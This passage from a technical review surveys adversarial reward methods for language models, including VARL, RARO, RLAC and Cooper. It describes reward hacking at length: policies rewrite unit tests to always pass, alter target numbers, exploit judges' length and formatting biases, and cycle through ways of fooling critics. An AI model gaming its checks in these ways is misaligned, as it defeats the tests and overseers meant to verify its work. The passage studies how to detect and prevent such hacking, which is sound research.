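Wiliński and colleagues advise against comparing the two columns closely, because Gemini judged them in separate batches. The separate judging could easily account for the difference between 83.7% and 85.8%. A gap of 25 points is much harder to explain that way, especially since the SFT model trained on 500 demonstrations scored almost the same in both sets of comparisons (57.9% and 58.0%).

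Choosing the features well can therefore give most of the benefit of online retraining, at least when one feature causes most of the trouble. It also takes less computation, but the developer has to know which feature to remove, whereas retraining corrected the length weight without anyone having identified length as the problem. A discriminator that takes full text as input has no separate length feature to remove, although a developer can give it a summary instead. *Right in the Right Way* found that using summaries made training on stories steadier, because the discriminator had relied on the length of the full stories.

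Removing one shortcut can also expose another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an ordinary reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy also became more confident in its answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

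PARED's seven-feature version ignores length rather than penalising it, so it gives the policy no direct reason to leave out caveats or detail. The policy could still exploit the remaining features, for example by writing in a way that Gemma overrates, and a good win rate does not rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring other properties of the trained policy's responses, including confidence and sycophancy, whenever a developer removes a bias from the reward.

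A developer can also keep the reward model and control length separately. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a length penalty led policies to shorten their responses at the expense of the task. They instead multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group. A short but useless response then gains little, because its reward was already low. This method requires positive rewards, so it would not work directly with log D, which is always negative. Multiplying a negative reward by a smaller factor would bring it closer to zero and favour longer responses.

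### One judge and no human demonstrations

Every PARED win rate relies on Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this model on pairs of responses that an unbiased judge should call ties. Its preference for the longer response, measured as the share of wins for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, was 0.24. Its preference for text with markdown formatting over the same content in plain prose was 0.72. On a sample of these formatting pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

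A policy that picked up GPT-5.1's formatting could therefore gain without giving better answers. The bias towards length has limits, since the policy that wrote 1,480 tokens did badly, but it could still have favoured the online policy, whose responses were moderately longer than the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that style and length may account for part of the gains, and that their confidence intervals do not cover variation between judges or training runs.

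GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote all the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that people did. The experiments are therefore closer to GAD's distillation than to imitating humans. Responses from many human writers would probably vary more in length, style and quality than those of one model following fixed instructions. Eight averages and their products might describe such varied responses poorly.

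## VARL: a discriminator combined with a correctness check

A source-labelled discriminator rewards responses for resembling the demonstrations, whether or not they are right. A verifier checks only the answer, so a program can pass all its unit tests after a complete rewrite when the user wanted one line fixed. *Right in the Right Way*, a July 2026 paper from MIT, combines the two signals in a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The researchers tested it on bug fixing, story writing and an arithmetic task whose verifier the policy can tamper with.

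### Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them

The VARL reward is

reward = V × D,

where V is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration. Adding the two would be the obvious alternative. These illustrative scores show the difference:

| Response | D | V × D | V + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, resembles a demonstration | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
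| Correct, does not resemble one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, resembles a demonstration | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, does not resemble one | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Adding the two scores rewards a wrong answer for its style. It also gives a reward of at least 1 to any response the verifier wrongly accepts, even when the discriminator assigns a very low probability that a demonstrator wrote it. If the scores are multiplied instead, a low discriminator score can remove almost all of that reward.

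The MIT researchers tried both the sum and the product on two tasks. In bug fixing, the choice made little difference because D rises gradually as edits get smaller and look more like human fixes. In the arithmetic task, the policy trained on the sum could keep earning reward from hacked solutions, and the product worked much better.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found the same problem without a discriminator. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter policy for solving mathematics problems and for answering in fewer than 200 tokens. When they added the two rewards, the policy cut its answers to about 9 tokens and solved only 22% of problems within four attempts. Giving brevity a tenth of the total weight did not help. When they gave the brevity bonus only for correct answers, the policy solved 58%, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone, and its responses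 were 44% shorter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a similar gate for a search agent after simply adding the rewards failed.

Their gate is more lenient than VARL's, since a correct but long answer still gets half the maximum reward. They also tried a strict version that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. It too collapsed to 9-token answers, because a bare guess is occasionally right. VARL's product is less strict than that version because D is rarely exactly zero, but a correct response that looks nothing like a demonstration still gets very little reward.

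The product can favour a less accurate policy, because the average reward equals the pass rate multiplied by the average D among the outputs that pass. The paper's formula instead averages D over all outputs, which is right only if correctness and style are unrelated. A policy that rewrites whole programs, passes 90% of the time and gets a D of 0.1 has an average reward of 0.09. One that makes small edits, passes 50% of the time and gets a D of 0.5 has an average reward of 0.25. VARL puts correctness first when it scores a single response, but it can trade some accuracy for resemblance over the whole policy.

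### Why the reward is D itself

Wrong outputs always get zero, so the reward for a correct output has to be positive. PARED's log D would be a poor choice here. A correct output with a D of 0.5 would get −0.69, less than a wrong one, and training would discourage correct answers. The logit has the same fault whenever D is below 0.5. Other forms are always positive but have no upper limit:

| Reward for a correct output | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.999 |
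|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.001 |
| Logit | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Square root of D/(1 − D) | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 31.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Only D is both positive and bounded. With the square root, a single output that the discriminator misclassifies as a demonstration could outweigh dozens of ordinary successes.

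Using D also determines which measure of distance the policy reduces. If the demonstrations contain output y with probability p(y), the policy's correct outputs contain it with probability q(y) and the discriminator is optimal, the average D is

1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum over all outputs of (p − q)² / (p + q).

Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap. In the earlier example, where experts split 60/40 between two styles and the policy splits 90/10, D is 0.4 for the first style and 0.8 for the second. The policy's average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, which agrees with the formula for Δ = 0.24. A policy that matched the demonstrators' distribution on every problem would average 0.5. This result depends on retraining the discriminator, because a frozen one would still reward overshooting.

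Bounded rewards have also helped with conventional reward models. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtracted the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response and passed the difference through a sigmoid. A 2-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on this reward beat its SFT version in 71% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 0.1% when trained on the raw score. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which lacks the value network that large rewards destabilise in PPO.

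VARL uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A very large reward would therefore cause a very large update, so the reward still needs to be bounded. Leaving out the division also means that a hack with a low reward gets only a small advantage. Suppose seven of eight responses fail and the eighth is a hack with a D of 0.02. Ordinary GRPO would give the hack an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would give a genuine solution in its place, while VARL gives it 0.0175.

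### Training the discriminator

The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's starting model with a classification head, and trains with binary cross-entropy. In each step, the policy writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The recipe has five parts:

- **Warmup.** The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the policy's first update.
- **Balanced batches.** Each prompt has one demonstration but eight responses, so the system picks one response at random as the negative.
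- **Verifier filter.** Only outputs that pass the verifier serve as negatives.
- **Replay.** Half of the negatives come from a buffer of recent outputs and half from a random sample of all passing outputs so far.
- **Accuracy limit.** The discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

Because of the gate, D has no effect on the reward for a failed output. The discriminator therefore doesn't need to learn to recognise failures, and the filter can remove them from its training data. Without the filter, the discriminator could identify many outputs by their mistakes and learn little about how correct outputs differ from the demonstrations.

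The replay buffers can keep outputs for longer than Ma and colleagues' 16-step pool, because an output from early in training can remain in the random sample until the end. This protects better against old exploits but increases the bias that stale negatives cause.

The discriminator stays frozen while its accuracy on the policy's outputs is above the accuracy limit, and resumes training when its accuracy falls to it. This stops the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, but it can delay the response to a new exploit. If the discriminator normally recognises 90% of the policy's outputs, an exploit that it misses entirely could spread to 11% of them before accuracy reached the limit.

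### Fixing bugs with small edits

The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty Python programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote out its reasoning before each fix, but the discriminator received only the problem, the faulty program and the fixed code. The human fixes included no reasoning, so reinforcement learning started from the Instruct model instead of an SFT version.

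VARL raised accuracy on 500 test programs from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the verifier alone. The two methods differed in the size of their edits, measured by the number of tokens inserted or deleted. VARL's edits closely matched the size distribution of human edits, while the verifier-only policy rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

One faulty test program stored the result of Python's in-place sort, which returns nothing, and used the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT policy corrected the symbol but left the sorting error. The verifier-only policy replaced the whole program with a different algorithm, which was also wrong. The VARL policy corrected both errors and changed nothing else.

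SFT and VARL without the verifier also produced small edits, but neither made the policy much more accurate. The size of an edit is easy to see in a demonstration, but its correctness depends on what the program does when it runs. If the discriminator could judge correctness, accuracy would have risen without the verifier, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that a discriminator can replace a correctness check on code.

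Edit size is also only one aspect of style, since a short fix can still be hard to read. The researchers did not ask programmers which fixes they preferred.

### A test the policy can rewrite

The arithmetic task tests what happens when the verifier has a flaw. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Countdown-Code* so that a policy can earn its reward either by solving the problem or by cheating. The policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 (for example, 54/2 + 29). It must return one file with its answer and another with the test. The training reward comes from running the returned test, so the policy can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes.

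The MIT researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 of these problems, after SFT on demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini had cheated in 10% of the demonstrations. The researchers measured true accuracy by running each answer against the original test. They defined the hacking rate as the gap between the pass rate on the returned tests and the pass rate on the original ones.

A policy trained on the verifier alone abandoned the arithmetic and rewrote the test, with a hacking rate above 96%. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy of a policy trained on the original test, with a hacking rate of 1%. Training on the discriminator alone produced little hacking but also little improvement in accuracy.

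A verifier's results alone would not have revealed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), constructs different definitions of correctness that fit the same record of verifier decisions, so the record cannot show which definition the policy is satisfying. VARL also has evidence from the demonstrations, most of which contain an unchanged test file.

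The measured hacking rate may not include another way to cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same Qwen model without SFT, the model changed the target number in the answer file to one it could reach, without editing the test. If the MIT check takes the target from the policy's answer file, the check would count this as a correct solution.

Two other remedies are simpler than training a discriminator. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked demonstrations before SFT, and a 7-billion-parameter policy then hardly ever cheated and reached a true accuracy of about 78%. A penalty for altering the files also reduced hacking without stopping the policy from improving. However, both remedies require the developer to already know what cheating looks like, whereas VARL's discriminator received no labels for hacking.

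### Why hacking rose and then fell

Hacking increased briefly around step 30 of VARL training, then quickly fell back to almost zero. The researchers hypothesize that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to classify them as the policy's work, which lowered their D scores and therefore their reward.

The density ratio shows how this could happen. Suppose the discriminator can tell only whether an output is a hack, and that it is always optimal. Since 10% of demonstrations are hacks, the D for a hack is 0.10/(0.10 + q), where q is the share of hacks among the policy's passing outputs. A hack always passes, whereas an honest attempt earns nothing unless it succeeds:

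| Hacks among passing outputs | Reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt, if 20% succeed | The same, if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

Early in training, when about 20% of honest attempts succeed, hacking yields more reward than honest attempts until hacks make up about 61% of passing outputs, so hacking should rise temporarily. As the policy gets better at arithmetic, honest attempts yield more reward, and the threshold falls to about 21% when 60% of them succeed. If the rewards were added instead, the threshold early in training would be 90%.

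This account explains why hacking fell but not why it fell so far, since an optimal discriminator would still make hacking worthwhile at 1%. The random sample of old outputs may have helped by keeping examples from the rise in hacking among the negatives for the rest of the run, so that hacks still looked typical of the policy after it had stopped producing them. The actual discriminator may also have treated any altered test as a sign that the policy wrote the output, even though some demonstrations altered tests too. The paper's ablations do not test the buffers, so it is unclear how much the buffers contributed.

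The researchers expect VARL to help prevent reward hacking when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour, but they do not claim it always will. If most of the demonstrators had cheated, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating.

### Why the KL penalty did not stop the hacking

A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its SFT version would be simpler than a discriminator, but it did not prevent reward hacking at the weights tested. SFT combined with verifier-only training had a hacking rate above 96% with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In the same comparison, VARL had a hacking rate of 1% with a weight of 0.001. VARL's main arithmetic and bug-fixing runs used no KL penalty.

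The researchers' explanation is that the penalty works token by token, while hacking is a property of the whole output. A hacked response can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so hacking adds only a small penalty compared with the reward.

Suppose the SFT policy hacks once in 1,000 responses and its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Hacking every time would make a hack 1,000 times as probable. At the highest weight tested, 0.01, this would add a KL penalty of ln(1,000) × 0.01 ≈ 0.07 but raise the average reward by 0.8. Even with a weight of 0.12, the optimal policy would hack in nearly half of its responses. The penalty would be even smaller if the SFT policy had learned to hack more often from its demonstrations.

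*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another shortcut that depends on a few tokens. The researchers studied policies that earn reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own samples. Such a policy can earn more reward by making one answer more probable without reasoning any better, and some policies ended up giving the same answer to entire batches of different problems. Training remained stable when the researchers blocked updates to the answer tokens, so that the reward changed only the reasoning.

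The MIT comparison shows only that weak KL penalties fail on this task. Fu, Zhao and colleagues got better responses from PPO when they raised the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. But a stronger penalty also limits useful changes. On the story task, raising the weight kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but reduced the gain in quality, and no weight brought them as close as VARL did.

A discriminator can also supply the penalty instead of the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained one to estimate how far a policy's overall behaviour had moved from that of a trusted starting policy. The paper recommends a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than the KL divergence when a rare behaviour becomes common. For the policy that goes from hacking once in 1,000 responses to hacking every time, the chi-squared divergence is 999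 and the KL divergence is 6.9. The chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one in four realistic settings, including RLHF. This penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, whereas VARL's discriminator moves the policy towards the demonstrations.

### Stories and the length shortcut

No program can check whether a story is good, so for the story task the researchers used a language model as the verifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each of the policy's stories with a human-written one for the same prompt, and V was 1 if it preferred the policy's. The 25,000 training prompts and their human stories came from Reddit, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring stories. The policy was an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unlike the other two tasks, this one needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.001) because Llama models did not train stably without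 it.

GPT-5.5 judged the final comparisons, to limit the effect of overfitting to the training judge. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The verifier-only policy won slightly more often, but its stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods. SFT stories resembled human ones on the surface but tended to become incoherent and repetitive.

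The test of variety used GPT-5.5 to label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. VARL's stories were more varied than the verifier-only policy's and closer to the human distribution. The test somewhat favours VARL, because its discriminator was trained on descriptions of some of the same features.

Those descriptions were the feature map for this task. Gemini summarised each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each, and the discriminator received only the summaries. Like PARED's eight features, the summaries contain judgements of quality as well as neutral description, so the discriminator could learn that human stories tend to be better structured or less predictable. Each story the discriminator scores requires a model call to produce its summaries, in addition to the judge's comparison.

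When the researchers gave the discriminator the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. Story lengths swung widely during training, and the policy earned less reward from the verifier. Online retraining had kept length from growing out of control in GAD and PARED, but here it caused these swings. The policy may have changed too much between discriminator updates, as in the two-style example. Summaries made training steadier and raised the verifier's reward, probably because they removed most of the information about length.

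But a summary, like PARED's features, can also hide faults that a reader would notice, such as a clumsy sentence or a repeated phrase.

The researchers call instability one of the main challenges of adversarial training, and write that they reduced it through engineering effort "but did not eliminate it." Their runs were also short. One pass through the data takes about 120 steps for the arithmetic task, 170 for bug fixing and 200 for stories, compared with about 1,600 adversarial steps in GAD. A slow drift like the one that lengthened GAD's responses would have had much less time to develop.

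## RARO: a discriminator that reasons before it judges

VARL's policy learned from its discriminator to make small edits, but accuracy rose only when a verifier checked the results. A classifier that reads a program and outputs one number has little opportunity to work out whether the program is right. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead uses a critic, a discriminator that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), comes from Together AI and MIT. It needs only questions with expert answers and uses the same language model as both policy and critic.

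### From demonstrations to a reward

The policy writes a chain of reasoning, z, before its answer, a. The probability that it gives the expert's answer to a question q is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to that answer. There are far too many chains to compute this sum, so SFT can't raise the probability directly. Cai and colleagues instead learn a reward r(a, q) such that a policy trained on it would give the expert answers the highest possible probability.

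With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a given reward is

π*(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) × e^(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-probability of an expert answer is then

log π_ref(a|q) + r(a, q)/β − log Z(q).

Only the last two terms depend on the reward. Z(q) sums over all possible answers, so raising every reward equally would change nothing. The gradient of log Z(q) is the average gradient of r/β over the policy's own answers, which gives

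gradient = (1/β) × [average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over policy answers].

Each step therefore raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. In the earlier two-style example, each style's reward changes in proportion to the experts' share minus the policy's, which is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for A and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 for B. The rewards stop changing when the shares match. Strictly, the second average should use a fully optimised policy, but Cai and colleagues use the current one.

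RARO then defines r as the probability that a critic, after reading one answer, labels it "expert". With this definition, the gradient becomes an ordinary policy gradient in which the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy receives 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO can train both the policy and the critic, including the critic's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

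### Why judging single answers fails

This first design becomes unstable as the policy improves. The critic has no other answer to compare each one with, so once the policy matches the experts, it can only guess. An ordinary classifier would then give every answer a score near 0.5, but a critic that writes a verdict has to pick a label. If it labels 16 equally good answers at random, about eight get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so GRPO makes some answers more probable and others less probable purely by chance.

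RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic names the better one or declares a tie. The rewards are:

critic's reward = 1 if it names the expert's answer, τ_crit for a tie, 0 otherwise

policy's reward = 1 if the critic names the policy's answer, τ_pol for a tie, 0 otherwise.

On the mathematical tasks, τ_crit was 0.55 and τ_pol was 0.6. The critic therefore gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie unless it has more than a 55% chance of identifying the expert's answer.

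One of the paper's examples asks for an expression that makes 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The critic evaluated (45 − 23) + (20/10) as 24 and (20 + 45 × 2) − 23 as 87, and named the first. Suppose that was the expert's answer and the policy wrote three more, two of them correct and one containing an error that the critic misses:

| Policy's answer | Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward | Policy's advantage |
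|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, error found | Expert | 1 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Correct | Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Correct | Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, error missed | Policy | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

RARO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the rewards minus their mean of 0.55. The answer with the missed error is reinforced most, but the critic gets no reward for missing the error, so its next update makes that verdict less likely.

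### Source labels and questions of quality

On mathematical problems, the prompt tells the critic to choose the correct answer, but its reward depends on which answer the expert wrote. The two criteria agree when the expert is right and the policy is wrong. When both are right, the critic can get a reward above 0.55 only by finding another clue to which answer is the expert's, such as notation. It has few such clues because it sees the final answers without the policy's reasoning.

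In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a conventional classifier to read the whole chain of reasoning and score its tokens. They argue that labelling all expert reasoning positive and all policy reasoning negative teaches the discriminator to recognise style instead of quality. They therefore count the policy's reasoning as positive if it reaches the expert's answer, and add expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the negatives. They tested three versions of the method on nine combinations of model and task. The best version for each combination beat SFT in seven of the nine, but choosing the version this way overstates the method's advantage.

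### One model in two roles

Using one set of weights for both the policy and the critic saves memory and lets a single GRPO step train them together. The developer can balance the two by weighting their losses. On DeepMath, a large set of math problems, the critic's loss had eight times the weight of the policy's.

Half of the critic's comparisons use the policy's latest answers, and the other half use answers from a replay pool of all its past answers. A RARO training step took 15% longer than a verifier-based step on the arithmetic task and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic must learn to judge before its verdicts are useful.

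Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Stable |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | Not described |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Not described |
| Critic judges single answers | 36.9% | Policy's reward varied much more |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% | Critic always declared a tie |
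| No replay pool | 35.4% | Critic's reward swung severely after about 300 steps, then training collapsed |

For comparison, SFT reached 35.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test problems, not counting variation between training runs. The benefits of ties and shared weights are therefore uncertain, while the evidence for replay, reasoning and pairwise comparison is stronger.

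Without replay, the policy appeared to cycle through ways of fooling the critic until the critic judged everything a tie. This is more direct evidence of forgetting than the Meta experiments with GAD provided. It also shows that retraining the critic on the policy's latest answers was not enough to keep training stable.

Even when training went well, the critic declared a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons after about 150 steps. If the policy was right about as often as on the test set, more than a quarter of all comparisons must have been ties in which the policy's answer was wrong. The policy earned as much for these as for ties in which its answer was correct. Validation accuracy changed little with the size of the tie rewards, staying between 40.2% and 42.0% when τ_pol ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 and τ_crit from 0.52 to 0.60.

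### Results with and without a true verifier

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In their version of Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In the poetry task, the policy writes a poem in response to a prompt, and the expert answers are about 40,000 published poems. The baselines without a verifier included SFT, three rounds of DPO, and reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable.

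| Task | Policy size | Original model | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5B | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 3B | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the human poem | 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier exists |

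RARO beat the best baseline by 13.7 points on Countdown and, with the largest policy, by 8.2 points on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. It achieved 94% of the improvement from a verifier on Countdown, and between 55% and 60% on DeepMath at every policy size. Checking a Countdown answer takes a few sums, but judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again, so a small critic is a much poorer substitute for a verifier there. D2PO's discriminator also helped least on a task where judging an answer was nearly as hard as producing it.

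The mathematical tasks suit RARO because their expert answers are reliable. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and the researchers discarded the problems it could not solve. DeepMath supplies reference answers that a program could compare directly with a model's answers. Labeling an answer by its source is therefore almost the same as labeling it by correctness on these tasks. Experts who were often wrong would provide a weaker signal, but the experiments did not include such experts.

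The critic nevertheless learned something about quality beyond recognising the expert's answers. After training, Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament among them, with no expert answer included. The tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Part of this gain may come from repetition, since an answer that appears several times has several chances to win.

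In poetry, the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate stayed at 25.0% with the same tournament. The critic had helped the policy write better poems but could not pick out the ones that the judge, GPT-5, would prefer to the human poem. Its written reasons also don't reliably explain its preferences. One sample praises "an abstractus timeframe-filled poem", and Cai and colleagues report that the critic can prefer very different answers at different points in training. The policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated during poetry training, although the validation score rose overall. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and was also the only judge of the poems.

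### What a critic with the policy's weights may miss

A critic that shares the policy's weights may make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy solves an integral with a faulty rule, and the critic uses the same rule to check the answer. The critic will then pick the policy's wrong answer as the correct one, and the policy will receive a reward of 1, more than the 0.6 it would probably have received for a correct answer. This example is hypothetical, since Cai and colleagues did not measure how often the policy and critic make the same mistake.

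Studies of other systems have found this danger when no expert answer is present. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and judge on school mathematics, with the policy's reasoning suppressed to keep its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. *RLVP* (2026) also tested a critic that was the same model as the policy. Even when given the rules, the critic almost never detected violations of those that require keeping track of earlier steps, such as the rule to read a file before overwriting it.

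RARO has a safeguard that Zhou's judge lacked. Every comparison includes an expert answer, and the critic earns nothing when it prefers the policy's. Training should therefore remove the faulty rule from the critic if it repeatedly causes this mistake. It should also counteract self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own responses, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures. The safeguard is weaker when the critic is unsure, because the critic can declare a tie and earn 0.55, and the policy then gets the same reward as it would for a correct answer.

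Separate weights might not solve the problem. They gave slightly lower accuracy in the RARO ablation, and a separate critic built from the same Qwen model would start with the same misconceptions. Zhou found that judges from other model families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge.

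Changing the judge's procedure helped much more. The Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. RARO's critic reasons before its verdict but is not required to commit to its own answer first. Requiring this would be simple on mathematical tasks, but it would not help with poems, which have no single right answer.

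### Retrained critics and outside checks

Cai and colleagues did not test a frozen critic, but studies of two related methods did. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to write judgments of short sections of the policy's reasoning. The policy's reward combined these judgments with the correctness of its final answer. On the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 56.3% when trained on correctness alone, 58.6% with a frozen discriminator and 61.3% with a discriminator trained alongside it. The competition has 30 problems, so training the discriminator instead of freezing it added less than one solved problem on average.

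*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a narrower task, which is to read a response and propose one likely flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. An external validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The labels therefore depend on the response's quality instead of its source, so the critic cannot increase its reward by recognising the policy's style.

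Checking one suspected flaw also takes much less computation than checking everything. In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter policy, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. The same fact-checking system served as both validator and final test, which may favour both methods.

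When RLAC's critic was frozen, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning. A slightly larger share of its facts were correct, 82.5% instead of 81.7%, but that score is misleading because the policy reached it by writing less. On programming tasks, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the critic that kept learning.

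Retraining could not make up for a bad validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, the 4-billion-parameter policy's share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% it had before training.

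## Cooper and Dynalize: correcting the reward with outside judgments

RLAC's critic improved because a separate validator checked each flaw it proposed. Outside checks can also correct a conventional reward model, and they measure quality directly, unlike source labels. Cooper, a method for mathematics, retrains the reward model on answers that a strict rule accepted. Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties that a language model writes during training. Adversarial Reward Auditing also leaves the reward model unchanged, but scales down its score when a learned detector flags a response as an exploit.

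### Choosing positives with a strict rule

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, start from a weakness of the programs that check mathematical answers. Their program, Math-Verify, extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. It often misses a correct answer in an unexpected format. On 1,098 responses from a benchmark called VerifyBench, it made these decisions:

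| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 534 |

The rule accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. There were 549 correct answers in total, so its recall was only 63%. Accepted answers are therefore reliable as positive examples, but 28% of the rejected answers were also correct. A reward model trained on the rejected answers as negatives would learn the rule's main fault, marking down correct answers in unusual formats.

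This fault would matter more as the policy improved. Half of the benchmark's responses are correct, but if a policy solved 80% of its problems and the rule's error rates stayed the same, about 60% of the answers the rule rejected would be correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in other mathematical datasets. The rules it tested had precision above 99% and average recall of 86%, and recall fell as the models writing the answers got stronger.

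Cooper therefore uses the rule to choose positives and gets its negatives from a language model, which rewrites a correct solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. Each training step has three parts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem. The reward model scores them with the reference answer in view, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. For each problem, the system picks a random response that the rule accepts as the positive. An assistant model rewrites it to produce the negative, and tries again if the rule accepts the rewrite.
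3. The reward model trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The system skips any problem that has no valid pair.

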